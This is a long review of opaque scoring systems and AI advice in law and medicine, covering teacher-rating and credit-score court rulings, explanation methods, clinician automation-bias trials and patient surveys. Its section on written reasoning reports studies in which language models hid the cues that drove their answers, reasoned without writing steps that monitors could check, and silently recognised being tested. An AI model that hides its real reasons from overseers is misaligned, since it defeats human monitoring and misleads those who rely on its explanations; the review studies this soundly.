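Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program that compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. Its maker, SAS, divides each result by its standard error and sorts teachers into five bands. A teacher at −1.99 therefore gets a better rating than one at −2.01, although the difference means nothing. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed only 20 to 25 percent of them a year, but it evaluated principals partly on whether the district met the goal.

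SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not recalculate one teacher's score, because that would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due process claim go ahead. He followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court held that their hearings were unfair because the samples no longer existed and could not be tested again. Smith thought the teachers were in one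 respect worse off, because nobody without SAS's code could reproduce an EVAAS score, whereas another laboratory can repeat a drug test if it has the sample.

The district replied that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith wrote that, given the district's policies, it "beggars belief" that any hearing officer would or could freely disregard it. The teachers also had evidence that the district made supervisors align their classroom ratings with the scores, which the district denied. If it did, a hearing officer might have taken the agreement between the two as confirmation, even though the ratings were partly copied from the scores.

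Smith decided only that the district could not defeat the teachers' due process claim without a trial. He rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. When Smith wrote about accuracy under due process, he meant whether SAS had calculated the score correctly, not whether the score was a good measure of a teacher.

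Smith also did not order SAS to reveal its code. If a public employer cannot reconcile a secret program with due process, it has to stop dismissing people on that basis, but the company can keep its code secret. Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet Smith's standard.

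### When a lender's score counts as the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for a company to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

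A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. Such scores predict whether credit applicants will be able to pay, as Noguera explains in an introductory note on the case. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

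The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would owe the borrower no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not have the information. The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score. A drug maker, by contrast, can usually leave it to the doctor to inform the patient.

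Under EU law, once a score counts as an automated decision, the agency may produce it only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A person who consents keeps the right to demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

Courts have since disagreed about how a borrower proves that the lender drew strongly on the score. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the lender had, because lenders pay for the scores, and required SCHUFA to prove otherwise. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg require specific evidence about the individual refusal. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer because the lender usually holds that evidence.

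OQ's case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in her favour in November 2025 but allowed an appeal. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the bank argued that it also considered income and existing debts. The court still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient, partly because SCHUFA had built a special scoring model for that bank's loans.

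Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to an algorithm that a public employment service had developed to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). Counsellors were to use it from 2021, but they were also supposed to discuss each person's wishes, career and reasons for being unemployed. The court did not accept that these conversations were enough to exempt the algorithm from the rule. The algorithm's calculation is an automated decision if it largely guides what the counsellor does and so significantly affects the job seeker.

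The same court set a limit in a later case about a mail-order company that had looked up a customer's credit score. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because a low score could have led the company to refuse payment by instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company did refuse. People therefore have a right to this explanation only if the score shaped an actual decision about them, which is hard to show if they do not know what the company did with the score.

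### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

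In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit the firm had scored automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let her contest the decision, so she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

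The words "actually applied" matter for opaque systems because a post-hoc explanation that does not match the computation would not satisfy them. The firm can more easily give an accurate account of what different data would have done, because it can change one entry, run the program again and report the result, even if nobody can follow the calculation. If CK learned that she would have passed with a different address, she would have something specific to object to, though she would still not know whether addresses are a good guide to who pays their bills.

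A firm that claims a trade secret must hand the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow this. The Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on OQ's score and explain how changes in her data would have altered it, but did not require the agency to publish its formula. By then SCHUFA had announced a new system that uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 and lets consumers calculate their own scores.

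Showing the method to a judge in private works if the company knows how its system reaches a result but prefers not to say. If nobody knows, the company has no explanation to show the judge. Since complexity is no excuse, the company might then have to rely on tests with altered data or switch to a simpler system.

### Whether the human could have decided otherwise

An Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of a credit score. The country's data protection authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. In *Loomis*, Houston and SCHUFA, by contrast, whoever received the score could, at least formally, have departed from it. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, argues that legal definitions fit such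 cases badly because they do not cover systems that assist a human decision-maker instead of replacing her.

A court can tell whether a person who uses a score is a safeguard only by finding out whether she could have reached a different result for her own reasons. The Wisconsin justices relied on the judge's stated reasons, which are easy to supply afterwards. Smith examined the pressure on officials, which is better evidence but shows only what they were likely to do. The EU court relied on how often a refusal followed a low score, which can also mislead because a careful lender might often agree with an accurate score.

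Suppose a loan officer sees 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuses 980 of them. If she would have refused the same 980 after reading their files without the score, the score changed no decisions. If she would have refused only 700 of them, it changed 280. Her refusal rate is 98 percent in both cases, but the bank could tell them apart by having her record her own decision before she sees the score.

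A reviewer also needs information that the program lacks and permission to act on it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the program does not consider, and Northpointe's guide recommended encouraging staff to override the score where appropriate. Houston's managers, by contrast, had a target that discouraged them from disagreeing with scores. Even a reviewer who is free to override an output may accept one that other evidence should have led her to reject, a tendency called automation bias. Mike (2026) concludes that people need explanations to contest automated decisions, but that explanations are insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

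### What carries over to a patient's consent

The doctor in the prostate case can have her own reasons, since she can ask the man how much continence matters to him. If her hospital or his insurer makes it hard to depart from the software, her position is closer to that of Houston's hearing officers. Her word that she would have advised surgery anyway deserves the same caution as Horne's. A note of her recommendation, written before she opened the software, would be much better evidence. A primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR could not write such a note, because she cannot read the image herself.

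Patients could also benefit from the kinds of information the courts discussed. Loomis could check the facts that went into his score, and a patient could check the age, test results and medical history that the software used. If the doctor can rerun the program, she might learn that it would have recommended surveillance for a slightly smaller tumour. That would be a good reason to measure the tumour again, and she could tell the patient so without understanding the computation.

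Other parts of these rulings are harder to apply to medical consent. Due process restrains governments, so *Loomis* and the Houston case do not bind a private doctor. A patient can refuse surgery, whereas a defendant cannot refuse his sentence and a borrower cannot overrule the bank. The patient therefore needs information beforehand, to make a choice, while CK needed it to challenge a decision that someone else had already made. The EU judges required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had used her data but did not require it to disclose how often its scores are wrong. A patient would probably need to know the error rate more than which entries in his record counted.

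The GDPR could nevertheless apply to some medical software. If a doctor almost always follows a system's recommendations, a patient in the EU could argue that the recommendation is itself an automated decision, as SCHUFA's score was. Because the system uses health data, the hospital would then need either the patient's explicit consent to the automated decision, separate from his consent to the operation, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

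The hospital's best argument is that nothing happens until the patient agrees, so the patient makes the decision, not the software. This does differ from the credit cases, where the borrower had no say. But the argument is weaker if nobody told the patient about the software, because he would then have accepted its recommendation believing it was his doctor's judgement.

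## Experiments on explanations and on the professionals who use them

The European judges who gave borrowers a right to an explanation assumed that a firm could say how it had really used their data. The Wisconsin justices assumed that a judge who had read some cautions about a secret score could give it the right weight. Researchers have tested similar assumptions, mostly in medicine. They test whether an explanation matches the computation by altering the system or its input and checking that the explanation changes as it should. To see whether doctors catch a system's mistakes, researchers give them advice known to be wrong.

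### Heat maps and feature scores

A heat map colours the parts of an image according to how much they influenced the result, so a chest X-ray might show a red patch over one lung. Some methods of making heat maps calculate how much the output would change if parts of the image, or the system's internal representation of them, changed slightly. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of the 51 studies they reviewed used one such method, Grad-CAM. Other methods cover part of the image, run the system again and record how much the output changes.

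Feature scores do the same job for the entries in a health record. A common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Suppose the software in the prostate case gives surgery a score of 30 for a typical patient. For this man, the score rises to 50 if the software has only his tumour size, to 40 if it has only his age, and to 80 if it has both. Tumour size adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes after age, so SHAP gives it the average, 30. Age adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so it gets 20. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this man's score and the typical patient's.

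The arithmetic is exact, but the scores do not show that 20 of the 50 points arise only because this tumour size and this age occur together, which his doctor might want to know. SHAP divides those 20 points equally between the two. The scores also depend on the "typical patient" the software uses to fill in missing facts, and they do not show whether age should count so much. Heat maps are similarly incomplete, because a red patch shows where the software found something but not what it found.

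Some early heat maps failed a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced what an image-recognition network had learned with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise anything, and then drew the maps again. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should. Some other methods produced maps that looked much the same, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. A doctor could see a convincing outline of a lung on such a map even if the network had learned nothing about lungs.

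Methods that pass such tests can help developers find faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. This predictor may well be accurate in the hospital that supplied the data, but the model would misjudge patients if visiting habits changed. Developers can look for such patterns across thousands of patients before anyone uses the model, whereas a doctor sees one patient's explanation at a time and has to notice the problem on the spot.

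### Written reasoning

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain of thought, the written steps can therefore help produce the answer. But most of the computation never appears as text, and it may determine the answer before the model writes the first step. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

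Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer in such tests, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues conducted in 2023. If a model gives the same diagnosis after someone inserts a false step, the diagnosis may not have depended on that step. The model may also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, so the test can be hard to interpret.

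Researchers get a clearer result when they plant a cue in the question. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could choose an answer because of a superficial cue and then give other reasons for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this kind of test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent.

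These rates cover only answers that the hint had changed, so they do not mean that three quarters of Claude's explanations were false. A comparable hint in medicine would be a note in the patient's record that a senior surgeon prefers to operate. If the software recommended surgery because of the note but its explanation mentioned only tumour size, the doctor would mistake the surgeon's opinion for an independent second opinion.

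Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether drug A is stronger than drug B and when asked whether drug B is stronger than drug A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

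*Lie to Me* cites a later study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The paper also reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on general-knowledge questions holds for cancer treatment.

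The newest models give little reason to expect the problem to disappear. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's to people monitoring for bad behaviour. Neither company was measuring medical explanations, but if a model can solve a case without writing down the steps, the steps it does write may not have contributed to the solution.

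### Looking inside the model

Researchers could avoid depending on the model's own account by studying its internal computation. Lindsey writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. A complete description has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

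One obstacle has been that a single neuron, a small unit of the network, can appear to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together and can't be studied without first training a second model to separate them. Cammarata disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to design flaws in older networks and to weak tools, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, someone would still have to condense the activity of a great many neurons into a reason that a doctor could use, and test whether that summary was faithful.

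Lindsey considers it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text than to explain the model completely. A translation can describe one internal state at a time, while a complete account has to cover every component. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

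The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people. A description could contain enough information to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. Other methods supported the finding. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are even less ready to be used to tell a patient the reason for his treatment, since nobody appears to have tested them for this.

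### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

A faithful explanation may still not help the doctor who reads it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail.

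Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The small difference that explanations made with the biased model could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points.

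The explanations in this experiment did expose the model's fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray on which the biased model diagnosed pneumonia because of signs of age such as bone density. The explanatory map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. They may not have known how to read the map, or may have assumed that the software had detected something they couldn't see.

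An average can hide harm here, as with the neglected group in the screening example. Suppose a hospital's system gave no explanations and behaved like the standard model for 90 percent of patients and like the biased model for the rest. Overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, so the hospital could truthfully report an improvement, but the other 10 percent would get worse diagnoses than their doctors would have made alone. If the biased share passed about 20 percent, the system would do more harm than good.

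Jabbour's team was unusual in testing explanations on wrong predictions. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting errors. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI on 86 percent of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI got them wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to prevent overreliance, and one of them presented contrasting explanations. Greater trust is a benefit only when the AI is right, so the studies of trust provide little evidence about safety.

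A recent trial with radiologists seems at first to favour explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The results in the table count only the top diagnosis on the ranked list as the model's advice.

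| What the radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot and correct errors. It helped much more than the ranked list did, but no more than a bare diagnosis. The overall gain of 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis must have come largely from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to write out its reasoning, and from radiologists being somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right.

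When the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. This comparison left out many of the cases where the format could have mattered, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy did favour step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning may therefore be a good way to get doctors to accept sound advice, but the trial gives much less reason to think that it protects patients from unsound advice.

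The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

### How often doctors follow faulty advice

Experts can accept a wrong output even when they have the skill to check it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

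This is a clear case of automation bias, because the evidence against the suggestion was on the screen and the radiologists were trained to read it. It also fits poorly with the legal assumption that doctors independently weigh what a maker tells them. A primary care doctor using IDx-DR has even less chance of catching an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that doctors will rely most on opaque systems where they are least able to check them.

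Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

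That difference is an average over all six cases. If scores were unaffected in the three cases without errors, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70 percent in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a course on AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. Every group also had access to AI, so the trial does not show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

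Language models can also improve doctors' work considerably. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, 58 doctors with AI training diagnosed up to six vignettes. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. Both groups took about the same time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts an earlier American trial with 50 doctors that found almost no benefit. Scores were 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without.

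The trial in Pakistan does not show that training caused its better result, because both of its groups had the training. It measured the effect of access to the model, although its abstract stresses the need for AI education. Without AI, the American doctors also scored far higher than the doctors in Pakistan, so they had less to gain from it. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to training could settle whether training helps.

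The good and bad results are compatible because a doctor who follows a system closely does better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and most systems are right most of the time. *Cognitive reshaping* reports both effects in a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The important question for a particular patient is whether his doctor can tell correct advice from wrong advice.

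### From vignettes to the clinic

Nearly all these experiments used invented or published cases. This has advantages. The researchers know the right answer, every doctor sees the same cases, and random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute differences between groups to the advice. Giving doctors deliberately false advice about real patients would be unethical, so such cases may be the only way to measure how doctors respond to known errors.

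But the size of the effect in a vignette study may be a poor guide to its size in practice. In the mammogram experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, half of the altered recommendations contained errors. A doctor whose hospital software failed that often would probably stop trusting it. If it failed once in a hundred cases, she might stop checking, and each error could be harder to catch. Vignettes also leave out much of what protects real patients. A doctor in a clinic can order another test, ask a colleague, or see the patient again next week. She is also busier than a volunteer in a study and has more to lose from a mistake.

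Some experiments have simulated clinical practice more closely. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care unit while an experimenter played the nurse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while the doctor was still talking to the patient, and notes that most earlier randomised trials had used static text or structured tasks. The timing could matter because a doctor who gets a suggestion early may never form her own view to compare it with.

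Studies with real patients have found that AI influences doctors less than the vignettes suggest. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 doctors received AI predictions with heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

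The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. It counts against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot's conclusions usually matched the doctors' own, their notes would look alike whether or not they had copied it. Neither study shows what doctors do when a system they normally trust is wrong about a real patient. A hospital could find out by recording doctors' opinions before they see the output and later checking whether the doctor or the system was right. A bank could do the same with its loan officers.

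### Passing the software's reasons on to a patient

Suppose the software in the prostate case writes that it recommends surgery because the man is fairly young and his tumour is large. If his doctor tells him that the computer recommended surgery for those reasons, she is making a claim about the computation that she cannot check. The experiments on written reasoning give her good grounds to doubt it. The real cause could have been a colleague's note in the record, or something no human would recognise as a reason.

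She can, however, check whether the stated reasons are medically sound. She can look up whether the tumour is large and decide whether that favours surgery for a man of his age. If she agrees, she can say, "Your tumour is large, and I think that is a good reason to operate." This is her own reason, and it is true whatever happened inside the software.

This works only if she evaluates the argument, and doctors may do so less often than they think. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted 90.8 percent of correct diagnoses when the explanation was also correct and 94.0 percent when it was wrong. Errors in the reasoning evidently did not deter them. A radiologist who repeated one of the wrong explanations would have given the patient the right diagnosis but told them something false about the reasons for it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a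 study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's explanations. Under one US rule on medical software, professionals are expected to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and reading a list of reasons does not ensure that they can.

If the doctor cannot evaluate the reasons, she should tell the man that the software generated them and that they may not reflect how it reached its answer. He would then know that nobody has checked them, and could seek a second opinion.

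The doctor would also have to be careful when telling a patient how accurate the software is. In the 2025 comparison of doctors with and without a language model, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. In Spitzer's trial, too, GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. A patient who hears the model's score without a doctor may therefore expect better advice than he will get from a doctor who sometimes overrules the model when it is right. In other settings, the doctor might catch the software's errors. The patient needs to know how often doctors like his are right when they use the system, and a hospital can learn this only by testing doctors and the system together.

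## Surveys and experiments on what patients want to know

A hospital that tests its doctors and its software together will have figures to give patients, but informed consent law requires a doctor to disclose them only if they are material. Under the reasonable-patient standard, researchers can try to measure materiality by asking patients. Findley and her colleagues predicted that many patients would change their decisions if they heard about AI. Hatherley replied that he knew of no evidence that people avoid professionals who use algorithms. Pollsters and psychologists have since gathered considerable evidence, but much of it does not concern patients' decisions.

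Patients may want their doctor to tell them about the AI, feel uneasy about it, or decide differently because of it. Those who want details may want the system's reasons or its error rate. People who cite surveys often fail to distinguish these responses, but a patient may want to know what software the doctor uses, just as he may want to know the anaesthetist's name, and still have the operation.

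### Who wants to hear about AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about using AI in their care, while 7 percent thought it not too important or not at all important. Pew also asked half the sample about particular tasks (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Of this group, 81 percent thought a provider should tell them if AI makes a diagnosis or analyses a scan, 72 percent if it takes notes during the appointment, and 56 percent if it schedules the appointment.

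More than half of adults want to be told about software used for scheduling, yet hardly anyone would refuse an operation because software had booked it. Wanting to know a fact therefore cannot be enough to make it material, which is a reason for caution about the other survey figures too. Some patients draw this distinction themselves. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a qualitative study of AI in heart care, most participants wanted to know about AI that was critical to their treatment, but some did not mind if nobody mentioned its use in scheduling.

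In 2023, Platt, Nong and colleagues asked 2,021 US adults how true it was that notification about AI in their care was important to them, and 62.7 percent chose "very true" (*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). The average answer was 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4. An earlier study with the same scale had found averages of 3.15 for notification about the use of patients' health information and 3.13 for the use of samples such as blood. People care more about being notified of AI, but much of what they express seems to be a general wish to know what happens in their care.

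In both surveys, white respondents were more interested than Black respondents in hearing about AI, at least when it affects medical decisions. Bridges argued that people of colour have particular reason to know about AI because it may serve them badly. Black respondents' lower interest does not refute her argument, since they may not have heard of the problem or may doubt that a notice would help them.

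Most people who answered these questions had to imagine the situation. Only 16 percent of Pew's respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37 percent said none had and 46 percent were not sure. Over 80 percent of the doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, points out that the association counted 17 uses and included doctors who were unsure which ones their practices had adopted, so its figure is not directly comparable with Pew's. But many patients who want to know about AI evidently cannot tell whether they have encountered it.

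### Unease

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, connect surveys like these to the legal test. They see evidence that many patients "would think differently about care" if they knew that AI had guided it. They cite the 63 percent from Platt and colleagues, along with findings that 60 percent of US adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI, that 70 to 80 percent had low expectations of it, and that only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

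The 60 percent comes from Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023). According to Advisory Board (2023), Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022 about a provider who relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. The word "relied" may have made people picture a doctor who leaves the decision to the software, as the doctor in the prostate case arguably did, rather than one who only checks her own view against it.

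In *Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust* (2025), about 20 percent of adults expected AI to improve their relationship with their doctor, 19 percent expected it to make care more affordable, and 30 percent expected it to improve access. These low expectations had little to do with the quality of medical advice, so a patient could hold all three and still think that AI reads scans well.

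*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) found that 65.8 percent of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, while knowing more about AI made no clear difference. The answers may therefore reflect Americans' views of their health system as much as their views of the software.

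Three of these four figures, all except Pew's, appear to come from a single survey, so the four are not independent evidence. The three come from national surveys of about 2,000 adults in June and July 2023, with nearly identical sample sizes. None of the four figures measures how many people would refuse care or choose a different treatment.

As AI has become more common, the share of Americans open to its use in their own care has fallen, from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026, according to a poll by Ohio State University's medical centre cited in Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four Americans is comfortable with a doctor's use of AI.

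### The AI-use penalty

Experiments come closer to measuring decisions, because researchers can vary what people hear about the doctor and compare their choices. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Each person saw three doctors, one white, one Black and one Asian. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and the other half read that it never did.

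Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with these doctors, follow their treatment plans or recommend them to a friend, and more likely to want a second opinion. The researchers call this an AI-use penalty. It did not depend significantly on the doctor's age, gender or race.

| Outcome | Share of variation the AI statement explained |
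|---|---|
| Willingness to make an appointment | 7% |
| Willingness to follow the treatment plan | 7% |
| Perceived competence | 5% |
| Perceived warmth | 4% |
| Wish for a second opinion | 3% |
| Amount they would pay | 1% |

These shares exclude variation due to the other features the researchers varied. An effect of 7 percent amounts to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the two groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "never uses AI" group would be keener to make an appointment than a random person from the other group about 65 percent of the time. The figure is about 56 percent for the amount people would pay, and it would be 50 percent if there were no penalty.

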